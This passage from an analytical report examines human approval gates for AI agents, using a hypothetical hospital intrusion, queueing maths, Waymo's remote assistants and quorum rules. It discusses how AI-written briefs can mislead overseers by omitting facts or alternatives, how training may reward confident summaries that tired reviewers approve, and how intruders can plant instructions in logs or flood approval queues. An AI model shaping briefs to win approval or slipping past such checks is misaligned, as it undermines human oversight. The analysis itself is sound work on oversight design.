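> Reversibility: Staff can reconnect a server in 15 minutes. Until then wards must phone for lab results and write drug orders on paper, and any resulting delay to treatment cannot be undone.
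>
> Deadline: 02:30. By then an intruder moving at this pace could reach the server that manages every login in the hospital.
>
> If nobody answers: All three servers stay connected, and the system calls the duty manager.
>
> Recommendation: Disconnect all three, because the risk of a hospital-wide intrusion outweighs one night of phone calls and paper orders.

And here it is in 40 words.

> I am 85 per cent confident that an intruder has stolen an administrator account and reached servers A, B and C. I recommend disconnecting all three now to stop the spread. Staff can reconnect them in 15 minutes. If you don't approve this by 02:30, they will stay connected.

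Some of the missing facts, such as the exact time of the first login, hardly matter, but others could have changed the decision. The maintenance booking might innocently explain the logins to A and B, and the wards depend on both servers. An overseer who knew this might disconnect only C, disable the account and have someone keep phoning the contractor, while another might still disconnect all three. An overseer who has only the short brief has no reason to consider anything except approval.

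The short brief also presents the theft of the account as a fact, when it is an inference, and wrongly applies the 85 per cent figure for server C to all three servers.

A better brief of the same length is possible:

> Should we disconnect servers A, B and C, or only C? C is probably compromised. The logins to A (lab results) and B (pharmacy orders) could be maintenance that a contractor booked. If nobody answers by 02:30, all three servers will stay connected.

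This version leaves out the copied password file and the time needed to reconnect, but it shows the overseer that there is a choice and what it depends on. To write it, the AI has to know which facts a careful person would find decisive, and that takes much the same judgement as making the decision. The overseer relies more on the AI's judgement as the brief gets shorter.

### The Cloud Security Alliance trial

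The Cloud Security Alliance's *Beyond the Hype* (2025) reports a trial measuring how much AI assistance speeds up security investigations. The alliance, a non-profit industry body, randomly assigned 148 participants with varying experience to work with or without a platform from Dropzone AI. Each group investigated two simulated alerts, one about a storage bucket on Amazon's cloud and the other about failed logins to a Microsoft identity service.

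The group with AI finished the first investigation 45 per cent faster and the second 61 per cent faster, with accuracy scores 22 and 29 per cent higher. The group without AI seemed to tire, as the detail in its reports fell by 27 per cent during the study, while the AI group's held steady or rose slightly. If the hospital's six-minute reviews shrank by the same percentages, they would take 3.3 or 2.3 minutes, and total latency would drop from 32 minutes to about 8 or 5.

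Dropzone AI had a commercial interest in the result. The Cloud Security Alliance announced the study jointly with the company, which is a corporate member. The Alliance says the company "supports the project but has no influence on the content". On its website, Dropzone AI describes the study as "commissioned by Dropzone AI". Random assignment makes the comparison fairer, but it can't correct for the choice of tasks or scoring. The researchers scored answers against experts' model responses, which represented technically thorough investigations, so a platform that produces thorough reports has an advantage.

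The choice of alerts is a bigger problem when applying the result to approval gates. Virtualization Review (2025) quotes the report as focusing on investigations "where humans are needed to validate a malicious finding". Approval gates are mainly for cases where the AI is wrong, and we can learn little about those cases from two alerts of this kind. Bono's phishing trial, with its planted mistakes, is a better test of them.

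Independent field evidence is scarce. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 core studies, only a small subset of which came from real operations. It classifies vendors' trials separately from peer-reviewed tests with working analysts.

### Summaries in emergency medicine

Emergency doctors also have to make quick decisions from long records, and they often begin with a "one-liner", a single sentence on the patient's history and complaint. In *Large language model-generated clinical summaries in emergency departments*, Golchini, Mehandru and colleagues (2026) had OpenAI's GPT-4o write one-liners for 99 visits. The notes averaged 5,598 words per patient, which would take about 23 minutes to read at Brysbaert's average speed. Twenty-one emergency physicians compared each AI summary with the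 treating doctor's, without knowing which was which.

The AI summaries scored 4.18 out of 5 for accuracy and 3.69 for completeness, compared with 3.40 and 3.25 for the doctors' summaries. Reviewers preferred the AI's version in 50 cases and the doctor's in 38. The comparison favoured the AI, because reviewers checked both summaries against the notes the AI had worked from, while the treating doctors also knew things from seeing the patients that might not be in those notes. Golchini and colleagues therefore treat the differences as likely upper bounds. They did not test whether the summaries led to faster or better decisions.

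In *Large Language Model Summarization of Physician-to-Physician Calls for Interhospital Transfer of Patients*, Wrenn, Behrens and colleagues (2026) used the same model to summarise 31 phone calls about patients with suspected heart attacks. Doctors who listened to the recordings gave the summaries an average of 4.6 out of 5, although pairs of raters agreed only slightly. GPT-4o is far behind the best models of late 2026, so these error rates are probably out of date, but the kinds of error are still worth knowing.

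Results from security work are more mixed. Banstola and colleagues cite an experiment by Kramer and colleagues with 18 analysts and 50 real incidents. In that experiment, summaries written entirely by AI often left out critical details or got facts wrong, while summaries that analysts wrote with AI help took less effort and were easier to read. Practitioners interviewed for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* (2026) valued AI explanations of unfamiliar logs and tools, particularly under time pressure.

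### How briefs fail

Omission is the hardest failure to notice, because everything in the brief may be true. In Golchini and colleagues' study, a reviewer of two summaries noticed that one didn't mention that the patient had a known blood clot and was not taking medication for it. Wrenn and colleagues' raters reported missing details more often than plain inaccuracies. *Large language models in healthcare*, a review of the medical literature, warns that leaving out a safety-critical fact, such as a reason not to give a drug, may do as much harm as inventing one.

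A brief can also be too certain. On several of the heart-attack calls, a doctor described a drug as an option or as ready to give, but the summary listed it as given. Two of the 31 summaries put events in the wrong order. Order matters in the hospital's case too, since a login to server A looks much worse if it came after someone copied a password file. In early tests, Golchini and colleagues' model attributed old test results to the current visit. Adding examples to its instructions reduced this error but didn't eliminate it. Mitchell and colleagues warn that training could make overconfidence worse. If developers count approvals as successes, a model may learn to write confident, easily skimmed summaries because tired overseers approve them.

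Leaving an alternative out of a brief is a different problem from leaving out a fact. The hospital's first 40-word brief leaves the overseer to compare disconnecting three servers with letting an intruder roam, which makes approval look obvious. Whoever draws up the options has considerable power over the choice. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that, before consequential actions, an agent could offer several options instead of one recommendation to accept or reject. Several options take longer to read, but judging by the hospital's figures, a few dozen extra words add little time.

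Finally, an attacker may have planted some of the evidence. An AI that investigates an intrusion reads logs, file names, emails and calendar entries, and an intruder can write to some of these. The planted text may contain instructions aimed at the AI, or a false fact for it to pass on. Bengio and colleagues cite work at Google DeepMind that anticipates attacks designed to show human reviewers harmless-looking summaries. In the hospital's case, the most important evidence against an intrusion is the maintenance booking. If the suspect account could edit the maintenance calendar, the intruder may have made the booking, so it is very weak evidence. A careful brief would state who entered the booking and when, and whether the suspect account could have changed it.

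Linking each claim to its source is one protection against most of these failures. Golchini and colleagues recommend citations to specific excerpts, and Wrenn and colleagues recommend quotations from the call. The university's companion attached screenshots of its lookups and laid out the evidence as an analyst would. Analysts reused its output in the closing report in more than 90 per cent of cases, and Banstola and colleagues conclude that ease of checking was the key to adoption. But the reuse rate doesn't measure how often anyone checked the evidence, and Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which people took the presence of citations as a sign of accuracy. Links to sources also don't reveal omissions, so a person or program has to search the records for what the brief left out. A second program could do part of this search by comparing the brief with the raw logs.

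Checking the briefs also uses up some of the time they save. In the pilot study *Human-in-the-Loop Interactive Report Generation for Chronic Disease Adherence* (2026), three physicians reviewed 24 AI drafts and rated them about as good as their own reports, but noticed no significant time savings because they were responsible for the result and still had to verify everything. If the hospital's overseers spent two minutes checking each 240-word brief, total latency would rise from 4.7 minutes to 10.6, because the queue would grow as well. That is still a third of the original 32 minutes, and the extra six minutes are probably worthwhile unless the intruder is very fast.

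### Approving a plan or approving each step

An AI's response to an intrusion usually takes several steps. Suppose the hospital's AI wants to disable the account, disconnect server C, search A and B for traces of the intruder, change every administrator password and then reconnect C. If each step needs its own 240-word brief and approval, the waits add up to about 24 minutes, even ignoring the extra load on the queue. With a single 480-word brief for the whole plan, the wait would be about 6 minutes.

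A plan can also be easier to judge than its individual steps. Changing one password looks harmless, but changing all of them during a night shift could lock out the staff who are trying to fix the problem. An overseer who sees the steps together is more likely to notice this.

The drawback is that the overseer approves later steps before seeing the results of earlier ones. If the search of A and B shows that the contractor really was doing maintenance, changing every password may be pointless. The agent may also depart from its plan. Mitchell and colleagues cite a study in which experienced software developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. With step-by-step approval, the overseer sees the exact action about to run, although people may refuse single actions less often than whole plans.

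For some work, Mitchell and colleagues suggest letting the agent finish a logical unit and then showing the reviewer all the changes together. This works for computer code, which can wait for review before anyone uses it, but not for disconnecting a server, which affects the wards at once.

The hospital could instead approve a plan with limits. Software outside the AI would allow only the listed actions on the listed servers, and only until a set time. The AI would have to ask again before any step that staff couldn't easily reverse, or if it found evidence that contradicted the brief. Singapore's guidance on AI agents, as Bengio and colleagues summarise it, calls for human approval at similar points: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits that the user has set. The hospital's first approval could cover disabling the account, disconnecting C and searching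 the other two servers, and the second could cover the passwords and the reconnection. The two waits would total about nine and a half minutes, and the overseer would know the results of the search before deciding about the passwords.

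## Pooled overseers and round-the-clock rotations

The hospital can also shorten the queue by pooling its overseers. Suppose it has ten, one at each site. With separate queues, three requests may be waiting at one site while the overseer at another has nothing to do. In a pool, all ten share one queue, and the next free person takes the next request. The average queueing delay then falls from 24 minutes to about 1.2 minutes, although nobody works faster and utilisation stays at 80 per cent.

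### Why one shared queue is faster

The Danish engineer Agner Krarup Erlang worked out the mathematics for telephone exchanges in the 1910s. His formula, now known as Erlang C, gives the probability that a new request has to wait because every overseer is busy:

$$C = \frac{\dfrac{a^n}{n!}\cdot\dfrac{1}{1-\rho}}{\displaystyle\sum_{k=0}^{n-1}\frac{a^k}{k!} \;+\; \dfrac{a^n}{n!}\cdot\dfrac{1}{1-\rho}}$$

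Here $n$ is the number of overseers, and the load $a = \lambda/\mu$ is the number of overseers the requests would keep fully busy. With 80 requests an hour arriving at the pool and each overseer settling 10 an hour, $a$ is 8. Utilisation is $\rho = a/n = 0.8$. Each term $a^k/k!$ is proportional to the share of time in which exactly $k$ requests are under review, and the sum covers the cases where at least one overseer is free. The remaining term covers the cases where all $n$ are busy, and its factor $1/(1-\rho)$ accounts for queues of every length. For the hospital, the sum is 2,136 and the other term is 1,479, so $C$ = 1,479/3,615 = 0.41.

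The average queueing delay is that probability divided by the pool's spare capacity:

$$W_q = \frac{C}{n\mu - \lambda} = \frac{0.41}{100 - 80} = 0.0205 \text{ hours} = 1.2 \text{ minutes}.$$

With a single overseer, $C$ equals $\rho$, which gives the earlier formula and its 24 minutes.

Compared with separate queues, pooling cuts the chance that a request has to wait from 80 per cent to 41 per cent. It also cuts the average wait for requests that do queue from 30 minutes to 3, because when all ten overseers are busy, one of them finishes about every 36 seconds. The share of requests that queue for more than ten minutes falls from 57 per cent to 1.5 per cent, and total latency falls from 32 minutes to about 9.

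| Overseers sharing a queue | Requests per hour | Chance of waiting | Average queueing delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 80% | 24 minutes |
| 2 | 16 | 71% | 10.7 minutes |
| 5 | 40 | 55% | 3.3 minutes |
| 10 | 80 | 41% | 1.2 minutes |
| 20 | 160 | 26% | 0.4 minutes |

Most of the gain comes from the first few people. If the hospital had good reasons to keep two groups apart, two pools of five would be only two minutes slower than one pool of ten.

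### What pooling costs

A pooled overseer handles requests from sites they may barely know. If that unfamiliarity adds one minute to each six-minute review, the pool can settle about 86 requests an hour, and the wait in the queue rises from 1.2 minutes to 8.1. At seven and a half minutes per review, the pool can settle exactly as many requests as arrive, and the queue never stabilises. Ten separate overseers who know their own sites would then be faster. The pool therefore depends on briefs that supply the local knowledge, such as which wards need a particular server.

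Overseers who don't know a site may also give wrong answers. *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, criticises Waymo, a driverless taxi company whose cars ask remote assistants for advice. About half of the assistants work in the Philippines and need only a local driving licence. The report cites a federal investigation into a Waymo car that illegally passed a school bus after an assistant gave it incorrect information. The report doesn't establish where that assistant was or what licence they held, so the case is weak evidence against using distant overseers. The case better supports not relying on the car to reject bad advice, which Waymo says its cars can do.

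Pooling gives more people authority over more systems. Someone who steals one overseer's login can approve actions at all ten sites, instead of the one site they could reach with separate queues. The hospital could limit each overseer to certain types of action, but each limit splits the pool into smaller ones.

Related requests may also reach different people. In the hospital's two-stage plan, the second request goes to whoever is free, and that person has to either read the whole history or trust the AI's account of it. The hospital could avoid much of this problem by sending follow-up requests to the first overseer whenever that person is available within a minute or two.

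On average, two of the ten overseers are idle, and a manager may want to save their salaries. With nine overseers, the queueing delay would be 3.9 minutes, which the hospital might accept. With eight, capacity would equal demand and the queue would never stabilise.

### Covering the night

An intruder can attack at three in the morning. To cover the night, the hospital can have overseers on call at home, keep a desk staffed, or hand the queue to a team in a time zone where it is daytime.

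On-call staff cost least, but they take longer to reach. Suppose an overseer needs ten minutes to wake up, find a computer and log in. With a six-minute review, a lone request takes 16 minutes, which fits within the 24 left before the average breakout of 2025. If the first person sleeps through the alarm and the system calls a second after ten minutes, the approval takes 26 minutes and comes too late.

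People also think less clearly just after waking. This effect, called sleep inertia, is strongest in the first few minutes, especially after deep sleep, and usually wears off in 15 to 30 minutes. An on-call overseer would make the whole decision in that state. The hospital might therefore let on-call staff approve easily reversible steps, such as disabling an account, and require someone already awake for the rest.

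Staffing one desk for all 168 hours of the week takes 4.2 people working 40 hours each, before allowing for holidays and illness. Small night teams also need more slack than large daytime ones. If the hospital's requests fall to 8 an hour at night, they would again wait 24 minutes for a lone overseer. Two overseers sharing a queue would cut the wait to about one minute, but each would be idle 60 per cent of the time.

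Long quiet periods make it harder to pay attention. In the 1940s, the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for two hours and report rare double jumps of its pointer. They missed more jumps after the first half-hour. This should be less of a problem at an approval desk, where an alarm can announce each request, but someone who has had nothing to do for three hours may still start slowly.

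Companies with driverless vehicles already run such desks. Interiano (2026) writes in *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* that the people who advise Aurora's trucks work 12-hour day or night shifts for three or four days, then have three or four days off. Tesla, replying to the same Senate inquiry, says that its shifts typically contain 7.5 hours of active work and that nobody works more than five days in a row. Both companies also let staff stop working when they are tired.

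Daytime teams in successive time zones avoid night shifts and sleep inertia, but they need several offices and frequent handovers. Overlapping shifts give overseers time to finish open cases and explain pending ones. Waymo's reply gives example shifts of 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m. Each overlaps the next by an hour, so covering 24 hours takes 27 hours of shifts. Waymo has assistants in Arizona, Michigan and the Philippines, and the night shift in Arizona runs from noon to 9 p.m. Philippine time.

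### Requests that arrive together

Erlang's formula, like the one for a single overseer, assumes that requests arrive independently, so a busy hour at one site usually coincides with quieter hours elsewhere. If trouble at one site raises its demand from 8 requests an hour to 18, its own overseer would fall behind by 8 requests an hour. The pool could take the extra work with an average queueing delay of about 4 minutes.

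A problem that affects every site at once leaves no quiet sites to help. Suppose malicious software spreads through the whole hospital and demand on the pool rises from 80 requests an hour to 120. The pool can settle only 100 an hour, so the backlog grows by 20 an hour. After three hours, 60 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 60/100 of an hour, or 36 minutes. If demand then returns to 80, the overseers can reduce the backlog by only 20 an hour, so the delays last another three hours.

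### Waymo's remote assistants

Waymo's cars send a question to a remote assistant when they encounter something ambiguous, such as an obstacle with no obvious way around it. In February 2026, about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026).

The assistants work as a pool. According to Waymo's reply to the Senate inquiry, software sends each question to a free assistant certified for that type of request. The answer arrives within seconds on average, and the assistant then returns to the pool. If one centre fails, the others take over its work. Only a senior team in the United States handles the most complex tasks, such as responding to collisions and dealing with the police. Waymo therefore gives up some of the benefit of pooling in return for expertise and tighter control.

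The cars keep making decisions while they wait and resolve the vast majority of questions before an assistant replies, so most of these questions are not approval gates.

The median one-way network delay is about 150 milliseconds for Waymo's assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad. Markey's report treats the difference as a safety risk and cites research suggesting that 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. But Waymo's assistants don't steer, and an extra tenth of a second hardly matters when a car has stopped to wait for an answer. A shortage of free assistants can add minutes to that wait.

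### The San Francisco blackout

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes ask an assistant to confirm that it is safe to cross and wait for the answer. In these cases the assistant does act as an approval gate. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* explains that the company added the check as a precaution early in its deployment and that it had worked in smaller outages. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

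The first signals failed around noon, and for some hours the cars had no notable trouble. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator in a filing that confirmation requests began to surge at about 5 p.m. Assistants fell behind, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for them, which worsened the traffic. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m. and resumed most of it the next day.

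Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area at some point. They made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes, though some had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. After over 96 per cent of the stops, the car drove on by itself. If one car in ten had needed an answer at the same moment, the requests would have outnumbered the 70 or so assistants Waymo had on duty worldwide two months later.

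Stanford CIS notes that some stalled robotaxis also blocked others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. A system that treats each car's request as independent, or a triage rule that ranks requests one at a time, can miss this.

City staff trying to get the cars moved had to wait as well. *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) records 31 calls from emergency dispatchers to Waymo's hotline, totalling two hours and 36 minutes, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. A stalled car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, another blocked a fire crew on its way to an active fire, and a public transport vehicle was delayed by 41 minutes. Firefighters also had to move a Waymo car at the substation, but their first unit arrived at 2:20 p.m., long before the surge, so the backlog probably didn't cause that obstruction.

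City supervisors questioned Waymo at a hearing on 2 March 2026. SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, reports that Waymo apologised and blamed the surge for its slow responses to its cars and to hotline calls. The authority counted at least 63 cars that people had to retrieve by hand. SFCTA and KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) both report that over 1,500 robotaxis stalled, but that figure is the number of stops, not cars.

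Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving safety quoted by Fortune (2025), saw no sign of a software failure in the cars and called it an "operational management failure". The timeline supports this view. Signals had been dark for about five hours when the surge began, and the company then took nearly another hour to suspend the service. There had also been an earlier warning about the hotline on 8 June 2025, when, according to SFMTA, dispatchers spent 38 minutes on five calls without an effective response.

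At the hearing, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said that the company analyses demand in detail and can add assistants to match. Such planning suits evening rushes and busy weekends. It is much less useful for events that the forecast misses, unless extra assistants can start within minutes.

Waymo has since added an internal alert that warns staff when questions about dark signals suddenly increase. Staff can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context. This is a form of filtering, since the cars then send fewer questions and cross more dark signals without a human answer. The company also described a triage-type system for operational problems, more training for hotline staff and better staffing during major incidents. It gave no figure for the additional staff and declined to disclose its ratio of assistants to cars.

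Another way to protect the pool is to reduce the number of vehicles that might need help. Zoox, a Waymo competitor, monitors how busy its remote staff are and makes fewer robotaxis available when necessary, according to its reply to the Senate inquiry. In November 2026, Waymo announced a pause in Bay Area rides ahead of forecast storms, according to ABC News's *Waymo pausing service in San Francisco Bay Area* (2026). Whatever Waymo's reasons, a pause like this also reduces requests for help. Adding assistants can't solve every problem that affects many cars at once. The Next Web's *Waymo’s robotaxis stalled, snarled traffic, and drove into fireworks on July 4* (2026) describes dozens of cars stuck in gridlock after a fireworks show, several with flat batteries.

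KQED reports that a California law required driverless car companies to have a hotline for first responders by 1 July 2026, with a human operator answering within 30 seconds. ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations* reports the same limit in new rules from the state's motor vehicle department.

Erlang's formula shows how many overseers the hospital would need to meet a limit like this. With ten pooled overseers, about 35 per cent of requests would wait more than 30 seconds for someone to become free. With twelve, about 10 per cent would, and with fifteen, about 1 per cent. Each of the fifteen would be busy only 53 per cent of the time, but together they could handle the surge to 120 requests an hour with an average wait of about 40 seconds.

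### Surges that an attacker causes

An intruder could deliberately flood the hospital's overseers with false alarms, whereas the blackout was not aimed at Waymo's assistants. Forty extra requests an hour, or one every 90 seconds, would raise demand on the pool of ten from 80 requests an hour to 120. An AI agent working at the speed Meyers estimated could easily send that many.

A sudden burst works faster, since fifty false requests at once give the pool half an hour of work. A genuine request to isolate a server would then wait behind them, and an intruder moving at the average speed for 2025 would break out to other machines before anyone read it. At night, with two overseers on duty, ten false requests would have the same effect. Under *SARC*'s rule of refusal by default, the flood would block the defence altogether. Requiring several people to review each request would make the pool even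 easier to overload.

Hiring more overseers helps only until the intruder sends more false alarms, which takes almost no effort. Grouping alarms is more promising. If fifty alarms involve the same account, the AI can present them as one request for an overseer to settle with one decision. But the intruder may then try to get the genuine alarm grouped with the false ones, so the AI should point out in the brief any alarm that differs from the rest.

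Postponing routine requests during a surge would also free much of the pool to respond to the attack. A sudden jump in requests is itself a sign that something is wrong, so the system could call in off-duty overseers as soon as the rate rises, before the queue grows.

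## Parallel approvers: the first answer or a quorum

A pool sends each request to the next free overseer. Parallel review sends each request to several overseers at once. The hospital could then act on the first answer, which saves time, or wait until a set number of overseers agree (a quorum), which should prevent mistakes. Both options take more of the overseers' time than a pool does, and if everyone reads the same brief, a quorum prevents fewer mistakes than one might expect.

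### How much time parallel review saves

Suppose short briefs have cut the hospital's average review from six minutes to 90 seconds. Every overseer needs 20 seconds to open the request, read it and press a button. The remaining time varies, because one person decides at once while another checks a detail or finishes a phone call. An exponential distribution, with many short times and a few long ones, is a common model for this random part, and its mean here is 70 seconds.

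With five overseers at work, answers arrive five times as fast as from one, so the random part of the first answer averages 70/5 = 14 seconds. Four people are then still working, and the next answer takes another 70/4 = 17.5 seconds. The average time until $k$ of $n$ overseers have answered is

$$T = 20 + 70\left(\frac{1}{n} + \frac{1}{n-1} + \dots + \frac{1}{n-k+1}\right) \text{ seconds}.$$

| Answer needed | Average time | Chance of taking over three minutes |
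|---|---|---|
| One overseer alone | 90 seconds | 10% |
| First of two | 55 seconds | 1% |
| First of five | 34 seconds | 0.001% |
| Third of five | 75 seconds | 0.9% |
| Last of five | 180 seconds | 42% |

On average, waiting for three of five overseers to answer is only slightly faster than asking one person. But a very long wait is much less likely, because two distracted overseers can't hold up the decision.

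Adding approvers shortens only the random part of the response time. The first of ten answers in 27 seconds, and the first of a hundred still needs more than 20. Even the random part shrinks only if it differs between people. If half of the 70 random seconds comes from the case, for example because a log loads slowly for everyone, the first of five takes 20 + 35 + 7 = 62 seconds.

At night, the hospital can call two on-call overseers at once and let the first to respond review the case alone. When it called the second person only after ten minutes without a reply, approval took 26 minutes. Calling both at the start brings that back to 16 minutes if either wakes up promptly. If each sleeps through one alarm in ten, independently of each other, both will sleep through one in a hundred.

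### The load on the overseers

At 80 requests an hour, giving each request one 90-second review takes 20 per cent of ten overseers' time. Giving each request five full reviews takes all of their time, so the queue grows without limit.

The hospital therefore has to cancel the remaining reviews once the answer is certain. Under a first-of-five rule, five people then spend 34 seconds each on a request, and utilisation is 38 per cent. Under a three-of-five rule, the first two to finish spend 34 and 51.5 seconds, and the other three spend 75 each. The total is 310 seconds, and utilisation is 69 per cent.

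Those percentages make the quorum look better than it is, because each request needs five people at the same time. Suppose the ten overseers form two fixed teams of five that share a queue. Erlang's formula, adjusted because team times vary less than individual ones, gives an average queueing delay of about 3 seconds for the first-of-five rule and 100 seconds for the three-of-five rule. Under the three-of-five rule, the teams are occupied 83 per cent of the time, since members who finish early wait for the third answer. Queueing and review then take about 175 seconds in total, nearly twice as long as in a pool with one review per request. Letting idle members start on the next request would save some of this time.

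Bigger teams can also be slower. If all ten overseers review every request and the first answer counts, that answer takes 27 seconds once they start, but requests wait in a queue for about 22 seconds beforehand. The total is 49 seconds, compared with 37 seconds for two teams of five.

A surge to 120 requests an hour would overwhelm the two teams under the three-of-five rule but not under the first-of-five rule. The hospital could drop the quorum when the queue gets long, but an intruder could then weaken the check by filling the queue with false alarms.

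Cancellation may also lead overseers to leave difficult cases to their colleagues once they notice that, under a first-of-five rule, four out of five reviews make no difference to the outcome.

### How each rule changes the mistakes

Suppose five overseers each judge 90 per cent of requests correctly, independently of one another and of how fast they answer. How the hospital combines their answers then determines which mistakes it makes.

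| Rule | Harmful request goes ahead | Sound request refused |
|---|---|---|
| First answer of five counts | 10% | 10% |
| Any one approval is enough | 41% | 0.001% |
| Three of five must agree | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| Any one refusal is enough | 0.001% | 41% |

With five people, there is a 41 per cent chance that at least one makes a mistake. That person can let a harmful action through if one approval is enough, or block a sound one if one refusal is enough. Requiring all five to approve also means waiting for the slowest, who takes 180 seconds on average.

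The three-of-five rule makes both mistakes rare. When the first three answers disagree, it has to wait for a fourth or fifth, which raises its average time from 75 seconds to 88, not counting any queueing.

Speed and accuracy are probably related in practice, which is a serious problem for the first-answer rule. Suppose one of the five rubber-stamps every request after an average of 30 seconds, while the others work as before. That person gives the first answer 64 per cent of the time. The average response time falls from 34 seconds to 26, which looks like an improvement if only latency is measured, but the catch rate (the share of requests that should be refused that are refused) falls from 90 per cent to 33. Sending each request to one of the five at random would catch 72 per cent. The three-of-five rule would still catch 95 per cent, because the other four can outvote the rubber-stamper.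 If any one approval were enough, the catch rate would be zero, because the rubber-stamper approves every request.

An intruder with one stolen login could similarly approve anything under the any-approval rule and block every defensive action under the any-refusal rule. With a quorum of three, the intruder would have to steal three logins. The hospital could therefore let one person approve easily reversible steps and require a quorum to disconnect the pharmacy's server.

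A quorum also needs a default for when too few people are available. If a request needs three approvals and only two overseers are on duty at night, it can't be approved. The US Supreme Court had a similar problem in October 2026, when four of its nine justices withdrew from a copyright case, leaving it one short of the six it needs to act. (Courts use "quorum" for the number who must take part, not the number who must agree.) Hicks (2026), in *Supreme Court Can’t Take up Copyright Case*, explains that the lower court's ruling stood by default, although the justices had not endorsed it.

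### Condorcet's theorem and the shared brief

The Marquis de Condorcet, a French mathematician, published the main argument for trusting a majority in 1785. If an odd number $n$ of voters are each right with probability $p$, independently of one another, the majority is right with probability

$$P_n = \sum_{k=(n+1)/2}^{n} \binom{n}{k}\, p^k (1-p)^{n-k}.$$

Under his jury theorem, this probability rises towards certainty as the group grows if $p$ is above one half, and falls towards zero if $p$ is below one half. If three reviewers are each right 90 per cent of the time, all three are right in 72.9 per cent of cases and exactly two in another 24.3 per cent, so the majority is right in 97.2 per cent.

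The theorem requires the reviewers' mistakes to be independent. If they all read one AI-written brief, a misleading brief can mislead them all. Suppose this happens in 5 per cent of cases, and in the rest each reviewer is right 90 per cent of the time. The majority of three is then right in 0.95 × 97.2 = 92.3 per cent of cases.

| Reviewers | Majority right, independent mistakes | Majority right, shared brief |
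|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 85.5% |
| 3 | 97.2% | 92.3% |
| 5 | 99.1% | 94.2% |
| 7 | 99.7% | 94.7% |
| No limit | 100% | 95% |

The extra reviewers still help because they correct one another's individual mistakes. But no number of them gets past 95 per cent, and going from five reviewers to seven adds only half a percentage point.

Sharing a brief also makes agreement much weaker evidence. When three independent reviewers are unanimous, they are wrong about once in 730 cases. When unanimous reviewers share a brief, they are wrong about once in 15, because a misleading brief produces a unanimous wrong answer every time. An organisation that treats unanimity as a sign of safety would then be overconfident.

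The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List proved a general version of this limit in 2004, in a paper on jurors who all have the same evidence. In Condorcet's model, each vote depends directly on whether the defendant is guilty, but in a courtroom, guilt affects the evidence, which then affects the votes. Dietrich and List assume that jurors' votes are independent once the evidence is fixed. They prove that as the jury grows, the probability of a correct majority approaches the probability that the evidence is not misleading, which is usually below 1. No jury, however large, can meet a legal standard that requires more certainty than that.

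With a decision brief, the votes also depend on an AI's account of the evidence. The brief may leave out the line that matters, even when the logs point clearly to the truth. Reviewers who open the logs can catch mistakes in the brief, but false evidence that an intruder has planted in the logs can still mislead them.

Even if a bad brief rarely fools every reviewer, a majority vote catches it only when more than half of them see through it. If each reviewer independently has a 60 per cent chance of doing so, a majority vote of three is right in 65 per cent of those cases, and larger groups do better. If each has a 40 per cent chance, a vote of three is right in 35 per cent of cases and a vote of five in 32 per cent, so adding reviewers makes the outcome worse.

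Bono's phishing trial gives some idea of the real number. Of the analysts who saw the agent's mistaken all-clear, 54 per cent still caught the threat, compared with 83 per cent of those who worked without its verdicts. If their mistakes were otherwise independent, a majority of three analysts who saw the all-clear would catch 56 per cent of such threats, far fewer than one analyst working without the verdicts. A majority of three working without them would catch 92 per cent. The 54 per cent figure comes from only 56 people, so the true rate could be below one half, in which case adding reviewers would make the majority less likely to catch the threat. Giving reviewers different briefs is one way to make their mistakes less alike.

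### The Supreme Court's cert pool

The US Supreme Court has relied on shared briefs since 1972. Every year it receives 7,000 to 8,000 petitions for certiorari ("cert"), which are requests to hear a case. SCOTUSblog's *SCOTUStoday for Tuesday, February 10* (2026) describes how seven of the nine justices share the work in the cert pool. One law clerk, usually a recent graduate, reads each petition and writes a memo for all seven justices, with a summary of both sides' arguments and a recommendation. Other clerks, and perhaps their justices, then review the memo. Any justice can put a petition on the list for discussion, and the Court hears a case if four justices vote for it. It refuses unlisted petitions without a vote.

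Samuel Alito and Neil Gorsuch are outside the pool, and their own clerks review every petition. Alito joined the Court in 2006 and left the pool in 2008 without giving a public reason (Liptak, *A Second Justice Opts Out of a Longtime Custom*, 2008). He is still on the Court and confirmed in August that he would stay for another term (ABC News, *Justice Samuel Alito confirms he's staying on the Supreme Court*, 2026). Gorsuch wrote many of the pool's memos as a clerk in the 1990s but never joined it as a justice. *Gorsuch, in Sign of Independence, Is Out of Supreme Court’s Clerical Pool*, a 2017 newspaper report, treats his decision as a sign of independence and work ethic but quotes no explanation from him.

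John Paul Stevens, who stayed out of the pool until he retired in 2010, told USA Today that it had reduced the number of cases the Court hears, because clerks take a personal risk when they recommend a case and so tend to play safe. A clerk may be embarrassed if the Court takes a case on their advice and later dismisses it as a mistake. Advising against a good case carries little risk, since few people will look at it again. When seven justices read the same memo, they all receive the same overcautious advice.

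Miller (2014) points out in *Law Clerks and Their Influence at the US Supreme Court* that one justice outside the pool guarantees that at least two clerks read each petition. With two justices outside, at least three clerks read it. Nine votes may therefore rest on only three separate readings, unless the justices in the pool check the petition themselves. Ruth Bader Ginsburg, a pool member, said she did her own reading whenever a case looked worth hearing. This protects against a bad recommendation, but not against a memo that makes an important case seem not worth hearing.

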